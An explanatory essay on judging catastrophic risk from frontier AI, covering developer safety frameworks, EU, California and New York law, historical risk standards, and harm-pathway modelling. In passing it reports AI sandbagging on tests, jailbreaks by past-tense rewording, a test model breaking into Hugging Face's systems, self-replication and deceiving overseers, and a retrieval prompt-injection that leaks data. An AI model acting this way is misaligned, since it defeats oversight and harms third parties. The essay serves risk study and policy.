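# Judging whether AI could lead to severe harm when evidence is thin

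## What the assessor has to decide, and why the evidence is thin

Risk assessment for frontier AI means judging whether the most capable AI models could contribute to very large-scale harm, such as mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and what their makers should do about it. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train these models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their models are general-purpose, so the same model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about virology. New York's RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

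In a safety framework, a developer commits in advance to run certain tests on its models and to add certain protections if the results are bad enough. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Nine set levels of ability at which the developer promises further safeguards, and eight state conditions under which it would halt development. The safeguards are mostly security for the model's weights (the numerical parameters, which a thief could use to run a copy of the model) and limits on what users can get the model to do.

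An assessment informs four decisions: whether to keep training a model, whether staff may use it inside the company, whether to release it, and which safeguards to add at any of those points. Under OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whatever the company's plans for releasing it. Internal use matters because leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. None of these decisions can wait for the science to mature, so the assessor has to give a useful judgment by a deadline.

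### The terms

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) defines risk as the probability of harm to people together with the severity of that harm, a definition taken from an international safety standard. The other terms are used to work out those two quantities for a given model.

A capability is something a model can do, even if nobody asks it to, such as finding flaws in unfamiliar software. A harm pathway is a chain of steps by which an AI capability could lead to a specific harm. For example, a criminal group might use a model to help it break into a utility's computers, and the intrusion might cut off a service that hospitals need. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has said it will require further safeguards. In its policy as of December 2025, Anthropic set one at the ability to give significant help with chemical,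 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with only a basic technical background.

Uplift is how much better an actor does with the AI than with other available tools. If a group would have given up with only a search engine but finishes the job with a model, the difference is uplift. The amount of uplift depends on which tools the AI is compared with, and OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons uses those available in 2021.

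Likelihood is the chance that a pathway runs to its end within a stated period, as in "improbable this year, more likely than not within five years." Without the periods, that estimate would mean very little. Severity is how bad the result would be. Two attacks on a utility may follow the same pathway but differ greatly in severity, if one leaves a town without service for a day and the other leaves a region without it for weeks.

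Thresholds are based on what a model can do, but their purpose is to prevent harm, and it is quite uncertain whether a given capability will lead to harm. Bengio and colleagues note that developers' frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical threshold for risk. A company can therefore know that its model has crossed a capability threshold without having any estimate of how much more likely a catastrophe has become.

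### Why the evidence is thin

Engineers in older industries have better evidence about how their systems fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure by breaking it down into smaller failures, giving each a probability and combining the probabilities. That method works if someone can list the failures beforehand and knows roughly how often each one happens. So few possible AI catastrophes have occurred that there are no such frequencies to use. Even with the 2026 incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems, the record is short. It is also doubtful that anyone could list the failures beforehand, because a general-purpose model works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

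The systems being assessed also keep changing. Bengio and colleagues report that within about a year, AI agents went from reliably completing coding tasks that take a programmer under ten minutes to completing some that take about half an hour. Much of the recent improvement came from refining models for particular tasks after their initial training and from letting them use more computing power on each answer. A developer can therefore build a much more capable system on a model it has already assessed. The report, published in February 2026, uses evidence from before December 2025, so it doesn't cover anything developers have released since.

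Attackers also adapt to whatever the developer has done. Researchers have got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense, and users can sometimes obtain forbidden help by splitting a request into smaller steps. Bengio and colleagues say that the success rate of such attacks has been falling but remains relatively high. A safeguard's test record covers the methods the testers thought of, and a determined group will look for others. According to Jackson and colleagues, the established frameworks for cyber risk are of limited help because their designers assumed human attackers whose characteristics stay fairly stable.

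That leaves testing, which only approximates real-world use. Bengio and colleagues call the difference the "evaluation gap". Part of it comes from poor measurement, as when a model uses shortcuts to score well on a multiple-choice benchmark. Part of it shows up only in use. In one study they cite, researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that most assessments examine a model in isolation and that few involve a representative number of human participants. The shortage of participants seems to deserve particular attention when the concern is misuse, because the risk then depends on what a person and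 a model can do together.

Test scores can overstate or understate what a system can do in practice, so the assessor can't simply discount them. They often overstate how useful a system is, because real tasks have vague goals and messy surroundings. But in experiments models have also done worse on tests than they do elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging, and models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A reassuring score may therefore be the result of a poor test, even if it looks like evidence that the model is harmless.

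### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call this predicament the "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and judge. A government that acts early may entrench measures that prove ineffective or harmful, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may no longer have time to prevent a harm. They trace the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to secrecy. Developers know what data they used and how their models performed on internal tests, and outsiders often do not. A developer's own assessor can get this information but still faces the gaps in scientific understanding.

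Rules based on computing power show how early action can become outdated. Some governments attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. That was a sensible proxy for ability while bigger training runs were the main source of progress. Developers can now also make a model more capable by using more computing when it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. New York's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, for example, includes later rounds of training but not the computing used to answer.

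Open-weight models show the risk of waiting for more evidence. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterward. Users can also remove the safeguards more easily than they could if the model ran only on the company's servers. Evidence of danger found a month after publication may help with the next model, but it comes too late for the copies already downloaded.

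Several developers faced the dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out the possibility that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They took a middle course and released the models with additional safeguards. The dilemma itself does not require that choice, because Bengio and colleagues describe two dangers without claiming that they are equal, and they make no policy recommendations. Which danger is greater depends on the pathway to harm, the safeguard's drawbacks, and whether the developer could undo its choice later.

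### Who pays for each error

An assessor can prepare for a harm that never comes, or miss one that does.

Needless preparation wastes the developer's money and time, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious competitor. Stronger safeguards can also make a system less useful, and monitoring aimed at malicious users can interfere with legitimate safety research. People who would have used the model in medicine, science or education get it later or in a weaker form.

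If an assessor misses a harm, it falls largely on third parties who had no say in the decision. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure, because a company's spending on developing a product does not include the product's full cost to society. Victims can go to court, but it is hard to trace an injury to a particular design choice, and responsibility may be spread over the developer, the firm that built an application on the model, and the user. Although a catastrophe might ruin the developer too, a company that assesses its own models bears much of the loss from a false alarm and perhaps a small part of the harm from a miss. Outsiders therefore have reason to want to see how it reached its conclusions, even if nobody has skewed a result.

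False alarms are also hard to recognise afterwards. If a company adds safeguards and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked or they may have been unnecessary, and the absence of an attack doesn't show which. This makes it difficult for an assessor to learn from experience whether past judgments were too cautious. Missed risks are usually easier to recognise because harm follows.

### What the law now requires

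Three laws have turned parts of this work into a duty, and they differ in how they describe the harm.

In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" came into force on 2 August 2025. The first is to evaluate the model, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out. The European Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a policy briefing on the report of that name. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, postponed duties for "high-risk AI systems", a separate category in the Act. The Act defines systemic risk by significant impact on the Union market, through a model's reach or through foreseeable negative effects on areas such as public health, security or fundamental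 rights, which can spread at scale. The definition sets no threshold in deaths or money. One of the Act's examples, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, is a chain reaction that affects up to an entire city.

California's SB 53 uses numbers to define "catastrophic risk". The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarises the definition as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they define and assess their thresholds. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal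 use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*), so the threshold is again more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must describe how they review their assessments when they decide to deploy a model or use it extensively within the company.

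The New York Act's definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or certain serious crimes with no meaningful human oversight. So a cyberattack in which criminals direct the model at every step could cause more than $1 billion in damage and still fall outside the definition. The Act also excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, which is roughly the idea of uplift in legal terms. Its civil penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and they apply to failures such as missing documents, false statements and breaches of the developer's own framework. They do little to make the company bear the cost of a catastrophe that an assessment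 missed.

Jackson and colleagues find that the EU and California rules largely leave undefined how an assessor should reach a judgment. They also find that the EU's Code of Practice, which supports compliance with the AI Act, calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. Assessors face this problem from the first step, when they choose which pathways to harm to examine. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses credibility as its criterion for this choice, and the EU Code has its own wording.

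## Deciding whether a harm pathway is credible or speculative

Assessors can think of far more routes to disaster than they have time to study, so they need a way to choose which ones to study. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how the Forum's members (then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) do this.

The Forum considers safety frameworks most valuable for risks with four features. First, the model makes the risk worse than existing tools such as search engines already do. Second, the harm could be severe and widespread, by which the Forum means serious harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in economic damage. Third, there is a credible pathway to that harm. Fourth, the damage could be immediate or irreversible, so developers may have no time to react once it starts.

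The Forum does not define "credible", but it says that a risk "can be credible even if it's unlikely to occur", and that some possible catastrophes are bad enough to justify including improbable scenarios. It also warns developers against "becoming overly speculative" when they allow for future advances in capability. These statements are consistent if credibility means how well the steps of a pathway are supported, and likelihood means the chance that all of them happen. A large asteroid hitting the Earth next year is very unlikely but credible, because astronomers understand the mechanism and geologists have found craters from past impacts. A pathway is speculative if it rests on a step for which nobody can yet give a mechanism or any evidence. Such a pathway might be more likely than the asteroid impact, but an assessor has no basis for judging it.

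A harm pathway isn't speculative just because the harm has never happened. The Forum lists three areas that its members increasingly agree on: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as a system that pursues aims its developers never intended. The Forum includes autonomous behaviour even though it calls the risks "entirely novel" and says that no established way of assessing them exists.

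### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has a longer list of conditions. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company commits to tracking a capability, which means testing for it before releases and preparing safeguards in advance, if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
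- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could have brought about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with those attackers, using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately, or it would become inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Three areas passed in April 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a system's ability to speed up AI research, including work on itself).

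Only the first criterion is about credibility, and it is fairly easy to meet. OpenAI requires a pathway but does not ask how probable it is or whether anything similar has occurred. In a footnote, the company accepts that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

The severity criterion is much harder to meet. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion and killed nobody would be catastrophic by the Forum's standard but would fall short of OpenAI's. OpenAI uses a far lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. That framework covers harms on the scale set by California's law, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so both thresholds are in use. An assessor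 who sets a pathway aside should therefore record the reason, because a new experiment could supply a missing mechanism but would not answer the objection that the harm is too small.

Risks that fail a criterion can still go into what OpenAI calls Research Categories. There were five in April 2025:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction
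- sandbagging on safety tests
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which covers surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or planting flaws in safety code
- nuclear and radiological capabilities

For Research Categories, OpenAI promises to work out the pathways further, develop better tests and publish summaries where feasible. Findings in some categories also have immediate consequences. If testers find sandbagging, for instance, OpenAI says it will either find a way around it or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability. However, OpenAI has not promised to hold back a model that reaches a set level of ability in a Research Category.

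### A danger without a test

It makes sense to want measurable risks, because a promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability is of little use if nobody can tell whether the model has reached it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) accordingly describes its tracked areas as ones with "mature evaluations".

The maturity of a test depends on how much work people have done on it and what information they could get, which have little to do with the size of the danger. OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons is an example. In 2025 the company moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked list to its research list. Some of its reasons bear on the danger itself, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material and specialised equipment. It also said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which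 concerns who may run the tests rather than the danger. In the same passage OpenAI judged that nuclear risks are probably much more severe than radiological ones and deserve priority in its research.

Sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do, is an even more awkward case, because the better a model is at it, the less reliable tests become, including tests for sandbagging. Requiring a reliable test before tracking a risk would therefore keep the most worrying version of sandbagging off the tracked list for longest.

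An incident in 2026 gives some support to the worry about waiting. The year before, OpenAI had put long-range autonomy in a Research Category because it thought the harm pathways were not yet understood well enough. Then one of its unreleased models, during testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. The breach shows that a behaviour can go from an immature research topic to a real incident in little more than a year. It doesn't prove that the "measurable" criterion was to blame, because cybersecurity was already a tracked area and the breach fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

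It would be better to use the criterion to decide which risks get a numerical trigger, and the other four to decide which risks to take seriously. OpenAI may yet do something similar. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company intended to involve outside organisations.

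OpenAI appears not to have published the rewrite by early December 2026, so the five criteria of April 2025 still seem to apply. Two weeks after the announcement, it rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity under the existing framework, as it explains in *Path to Astra*. At the end of September, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for the safety arguments it wants to require before large training runs.

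*People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's most recent proposal, from 30 November, suggests basing shared capability thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate perplexity easily, but a score is little evidence of whether a model could complete any particular pathway to harm, so this proposal would not settle the problem either.

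### "Reasonably foreseeable": an American rule and a European one

American environmental regulators had a similar argument forty years ago. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before they approve it. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that oversaw these studies, told agencies to write a "worst case analysis" when they could not obtain important information. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a federal appeals court required the Army Corps of Engineers to consider a supertanker losing its entire cargo in Galveston Bay.

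Critics objected that a worst case has no limit, since anyone can imagine something a little worse. The Council came to agree, and in 1986 it replaced the worst-case requirement with one that agencies consider "reasonably foreseeable" effects. These expressly included catastrophic effects of low probability, provided that credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and that it did not rest on "pure conjecture" and stayed within the "rule of reason", a legal standard of sensible proportion.

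The Council also told agencies how to handle missing information. If the information was essential and the cost of getting it was not exorbitant, the agency had to get it. Otherwise, the agency had to state that the information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible evidence that existed, and evaluate the effect using methods that scientists generally accepted. This handles the problem of measurement better than OpenAI's criterion does, because an agency could not drop an effect from its study solely for lack of a good test.

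The Supreme Court upheld the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had studied a proposed ski resort in Washington State, and opponents said it should have written a worst case analysis of the effect on a herd of mule deer. The Court held that the Act itself had never required one. It also accepted the Council's reasoning that the old requirement distorted decisions by overemphasizing highly speculative harms.

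The 1986 rule no longer binds federal agencies. After an executive order from President Trump, the Council withdrew all its regulations under the Act, effective April 2025, and left agencies to rely on their own procedures. The *Robertson* decision still stands, and the Act itself has used the words "reasonably foreseeable" since 2023. But the withdrawal removed the Council's explanation that those words cover improbable catastrophes, along with its instructions on missing information. AI assessors were never subject to the rule, so its withdrawal doesn't prevent them from using its reasoning.

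The EU AI Act also uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" in its definition of systemic risk, and the EU Code of Practice bases its process for identifying risks on that definition. Neither gives a probability threshold for the phrase. The Code does require every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A developer therefore cannot dismiss any of these as too speculative to examine, though it can still dispute a particular scenario. For other risks, speed and irreversibility make a risk more likely to count as systemic under the Code, whereas OpenAI makes one or the other a condition. Under the Code, developers also estimate when their future models will reach higher levels of risk, so "foreseeable" has to cover models not yet built.

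### Planning for the worst plausible case

For each danger in the National Risk Register, the UK government's public list of serious threats, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible form the danger could take after discounting highly unlikely variations. They then estimate how likely that scenario is and how much damage it would do. As the Forum notes, the register's highest impact level, "catastrophic", means more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in economic damage.

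Once officials have accepted that a danger is real, they use this standard to decide how large a version of it to prepare for. That makes it useful for an AI pathway whose mechanism is well understood but whose scale is not. It helps much less when the mechanism is in doubt, because officials can't discount unlikely variations without some knowledge of how likely they are.

Planners can also get the scale badly wrong. In the 2017 edition of the register, officials expected that a new infectious disease other than pandemic influenza might cause up to 100 deaths in Britain. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people. A severe coronavirus pandemic was more than conjecture in 2017, since the SARS outbreak of 2003 had already shown how one might begin. Officials accepted that a new disease could spread and kill people, but they discounted an outbreak as severe as the one that occurred.

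In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission used the "maximum credible accident" to decide how far a reactor should be from a city. Engineers chose the worst accident they thought could believably happen, usually the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. They assumed that the fuel would melt and release radioactive material, and that the building around the reactor would hold apart from a small leak. Then they calculated the radiation dose people nearby would receive. If the dose was acceptable, they considered the site acceptable too, assuming that no worse accident was credible.

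The method appeals to engineers because they need a specific accident to design a safeguard against. But it depends on drawing the line between credible and incredible accidents in the right place. By the mid-1960s, as companies proposed bigger reactors, the Commission's advisers realised that a melted core might break through the surrounding building, which was assumed to stay intact in the standard accident. In 1967, the British safety engineer F. R. Farmer criticised the method more generally, arguing that no logical boundary separates credible accidents from incredible ones, and that an "incredible" accident is often just a combination of ordinary faults. He proposed that regulators consider the whole range of accidents and compare the probability of each with its consequences.

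The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island fitted Farmer's description. A valve stuck open, the operators misread what was happening, and much of the core melted although no large pipe had broken. An AI developer could make the same mistake by designing its safeguards around one dramatic scenario and assuming they covered everything less dramatic.

### Two rules on the burden of proof

These standards leave open what an assessor should do when the evidence only partly supports a pathway. The philosopher Gregor Betz examined this problem in *What's the Worst Case?* (2010), with climate prediction as his main example. He compared two rules for deciding when scientists may call an outcome possible, in cases where they cannot give reliable probabilities and can at best say what is possible.

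Under the rule Betz calls modal inductivism, a scenario counts as possible only once someone has shown that it is consistent with what we know. Under modal falsificationism, a scenario counts as possible until someone has shown that it is inconsistent with what we know. The two rules differ only for scenarios that nobody has yet shown to be consistent or inconsistent with what we know.

A very large number of AI scenarios have been neither shown to be possible nor ruled out. Inductivism leaves these off the list of dangers, which keeps the list short and well founded but omits real dangers that nobody has had time to study. Readers may then mistake a lack of research for a finding of safety. Falsificationism avoids that error but admits almost anything a person can describe without contradicting established facts. If the assessor then prepares for the worst item on the list, whoever imagines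 the most extreme scenario will set the policy. Betz suggests reporting three groups instead of two: scenarios scientists have shown to be possible, those they have ruled out, and those that remain open.

In the summer of 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley on the design of the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If a bomb made the air hot enough, each fusion might heat the surrounding air and cause more, until the fire had spread around the world. Nobody had shown that such a chain reaction was consistent with physics, so a strict inductivist could have left it off the list of possible harms. The physicists treated it as possible until they had a reason to reject it, as falsificationism requires. Hans Bethe soon concluded that it would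 not happen, and work on the bomb continued.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later wrote out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a report dated a year after the first nuclear test. The reaction could spread only if the hot air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost it by radiation, so they compared the two rates at different temperatures. Where they were unsure how readily nitrogen would react, they made assumptions that favoured ignition. The losses were still larger at every temperature. At the temperature where the margin was smallest, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb then under consideration could make the air that hot, and a further source of energy loss widened the margin. The physicists still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and its experimental basis unsatisfactory.

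Falsificationism worked here because Teller's scenario named a specific reaction, and his colleagues could calculate whether it would sustain itself. Someone might instead claim that an AI system will one day destroy civilisation by means too clever for people to predict. That may be true, but it gives nobody anything to calculate, so it can be neither confirmed nor refuted. Under a strict falsificationist rule, it would stay on the list forever.

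So it seems reasonable to apply falsificationism to any pathway specific enough to refute, and to expect a developer to refute it before setting it aside. A pathway too vague to refute belongs in Betz's open group, with a note of what is missing and what evidence would change its status. OpenAI's Research Categories come close to this arrangement, although OpenAI also uses them for risks that are specific enough but hard to test. Refutations of AI pathways will usually be less conclusive than the physicists' refutations, which relied on well-tested laws. Most AI pathways include a person who might do something unexpected, so an assessor will more often show that a step is hard than that it is impossible.

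### Harms that are slow or spread out

All of this assumes that an assessor is looking for a catastrophe with a recognisable beginning. Andrew Maynard, who studies risk at Arizona State University, uses the term "orphan risks" for risks that organisations tend to neglect because they are hard to define or measure and don't fit the usual methods of risk management. They include threats to trust, dignity and social ties. Such a risk can have a credible pathway and still not qualify for a safety framework.

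Persuasion is the clearest example. OpenAI tracked it in its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, and removed it in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision as a whole divided safety experts, some of whom praised its clearer risk categories. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

Suppose that a model moves public opinion slightly in many elections over several years. The mechanism is easy to describe, since people already use propaganda for this purpose. But no single event kills thousands of people, the economic loss would be very hard to calculate, and the effects would not be instantaneous. They might still be irremediable if a government that gained power this way made itself impossible to remove, but an assessor would have to show that nobody could correct the problem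 earlier. California's definition would probably exclude the case because it counts harm from a single incident. An assessor could therefore exclude the pathway on these grounds without showing that it is speculative.

OpenAI replies that it deals with persuasion in other ways. It forbids using its products to manipulate political views, investigates influence operations, and supports work on labelling AI-generated content. It argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that a high bar for the Preparedness Framework focuses attention on the most severe risks. The Forum similarly argues that many developers have broader policies for other risks, and that a safety framework adds scrutiny for the extreme ones.

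This is a fair defence of having a separate list, since a test before release may reveal little about an effect that depends on millions of people using a model for years. But it doesn't explain what would make the company stop. OpenAI brought the subject back in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation", one of the risk categories in the Frontier Governance Framework. The company describes three levels of increasing capability for each of cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. For manipulation it sets no levels or threshold, calls its approach "exploratory", and says that monitoring after release may be the best response. Monitoring can catch an organised campaign that uses OpenAI's accounts, but a gradual change in public opinion with many causes would be much harder to trace to a model.

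### Two pathways compared

The table applies the standards to two invented pathways. In the first, a criminal group attacks a regional utility with a model's help. Criminals have attacked utilities before, models have broken into outside organisations' systems, and hospitals depend on power and water. In the second, a model acting alone shuts down most of the world's power grids at once. Different companies run those grids with different equipment, and nobody has explained the mechanism by which one system could take control of them all.

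| Standard | Attack on a regional utility | Simultaneous failure of most grids |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Credible. Include it if the model adds to the risk and the damage could be catastrophic. | Severe enough, but too speculative until someone supplies the missing step. |
| OpenAI's five criteria | Plausible and measurable. It counts as severe only with thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. | Fails "plausible", because nobody can identify the causal pathway. It could still prompt research on autonomy. |
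| EU Code of Practice | Assess it as cyber offence, a risk that every signatory must examine. | Assess cyber offence and loss of control in general. This scenario is hard to call reasonably foreseeable. |
| US environmental rule of 1986 | Analyse it even if the probability is low, and disclose any missing information. | Leave it out as pure conjecture. |
| Reasonable worst-case scenario | Plan for the longest and widest outage that remains plausible. | Plan for a smaller grid failure that engineers can explain. |
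| Maximum credible accident | Suitable as the event that safeguards must withstand. | Outside the limit, so safeguards need not withstand it. |
| Betz's modal inductivism | Possible, if the evidence shows that all the steps are consistent with what we know. | Do not count it as possible yet. |
| Betz's modal falsificationism | Possible, since nobody has refuted it. | Possible until someone refutes it, which is difficult while the mechanism is missing. |

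## Writing out a pathway and testing its steps

A scenario such as "a criminal group attacks a regional utility with a model's help" is enough to show that a pathway deserves study, but it is too vague to test. It leaves out what the group would have to do first, which of those tasks the model makes easier, and how long the service would have to stay down before anyone died. The assessor has to break it into a series of steps, each specific enough for evidence to count against it.

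Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds that writers on AI catastrophes mostly describe the danger in vague terms and seldom explain how a system would get from what it can do now to a disaster. Chin separates the hazard (usually something the model can do), the event that turns it into damage, and the consequence for people. In the utility attack, the hazard is skill at finding weaknesses in computer networks, the event is an outage, and the consequence is deaths or financial losses. Separating these helps because the hazard alone harms nobody, and the utility's own engineers could use the same skill to protect the network.

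### Naming the actor, the aim and the harm

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) starts from the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. Developers can identify possible outcomes by studying past attacks, asking specialists and holding workshops. For each one, they then write down who attacks, which weaknesses the attackers exploit, the stages of the attack and how much damage it does. They also state their assumptions about the tools, skills and resources the attack requires.

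The choice of actor can change the conclusion. Someone with no training may gain a lot from a model and still fail, while a state's hacking team may need little help to do great damage. The Frontier Model Forum notes that most frameworks focus on low-skilled attackers and generally don't discuss thresholds for the most skilled. It leaves open how to count a little help given to many novices, who might together overwhelm defenders even if no single attack were large. A pathway written about one group of attackers doesn't cover that possibility, so an assessor who worries about it should write a second pathway.

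For the utility attack, which is an invented case, suppose that the actor is a criminal group that has broken into office computers before but knows little about the equipment that runs a utility. Its aim is a ransom. The harm is an outage that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, which is the scale in California's law. To cause it, the group must:

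1. get into the utility's network
2. reach the systems that run the service
3. keep the service down long enough for severe harm.

The likelihood of the third step depends on the group's aim. Extortionists make money by promising to restore a service, and an outage that kills people brings far more police attention than they want. For the third step to happen, this group would probably have to do more damage than it intended or lose control of the attack. A group that wanted people to die would have no such reason to limit the damage, so the assessor should estimate this step separately for each group.

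### Working forward and backward

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on the method that nuclear engineers use to trace how small failures lead to large ones. The assessor traces a pathway forward from something the system can do, asking what each step would make possible, until the chain reaches a harm. The assessor also traces it backward from the harm, asking what must have happened just before it.

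In one example from Wisakanto and colleagues, an AI assistant looks up answers in a store of documents. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions. The assistant adds it to the store, later retrieves it during routine work, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to an outsider. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to describe both the steps and the mechanism that carries the risk from each step to the next. Pathways often turn out to be weak at these links. In the example, the attack fails if the assistant never treats retrieved text as instructions.

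If an assessor works forward from the group's skills, the utility attack has the three steps above. Working backward from a long outage shows that either the attackers or the utility's own staff could have stopped the service. Staff might do so as a precaution, without knowing how far the intruders have got. This happened in May 2021 at Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. Criminals attacked its business computers, and the company itself shut down the pipeline, which led to fuel shortages across the southeastern United States. This branch of the pathway skips the second step, and an assessor who thought only about the attackers' tools could easily miss it.

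Wisakanto and colleagues also suggest raising one feature of the system to its highest plausible level while holding the rest fixed. An assessor could imagine the utility group using a model that has expert knowledge of control equipment but cannot act on a network, and then one that has ordinary knowledge but can work on a network for days unsupervised. If only the second model makes the attack feasible, limits on what the model may do matter more than limits on what it may explain. Going through every feature this way takes time. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, so they accept less depth on each pathway in return for wider coverage.

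### Steps that evidence could contradict

"AI makes the attack easier" is a poor step because almost no result would contradict it. A better step specifies who does what, against what kind of target, and within what time. The table lists steps like this for the invented case.

| Step | Claim to test | Evidence against it | Where a model might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | The group can enter the network of a utility with ordinary defences for its size. | People of similar skill, using the model, keep failing against realistic copies of such networks. | Finding weaknesses and deceiving staff |
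| Reach the systems that run the service | An intruder can get from the office computers to the control systems. | Inspections show that utilities of this kind keep the two fully separate. | Explaining unfamiliar equipment |
| Keep the service down | The outage outlasts both the hospitals' backup supplies and the utility's attempts to run the service by hand. | In exercises, staff restore the service before the backups run out. | Probably little, since repair crews work on site |

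The last column shows the steps where help from AI matters. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to find the stages that most often stop attackers and concentrate safeguards on those a model could make easier. It also suggests matching each threat to specific tests of the model, which shows the assessor which threats have no test yet.

Marking a step that AI does not make easier is just as important. The third step here seems hard for reasons that have little to do with what the group knows, since crews can drive to a site, operate equipment by hand and replace damaged computers. If that is right, a better model will lead to many more intrusions than disasters.

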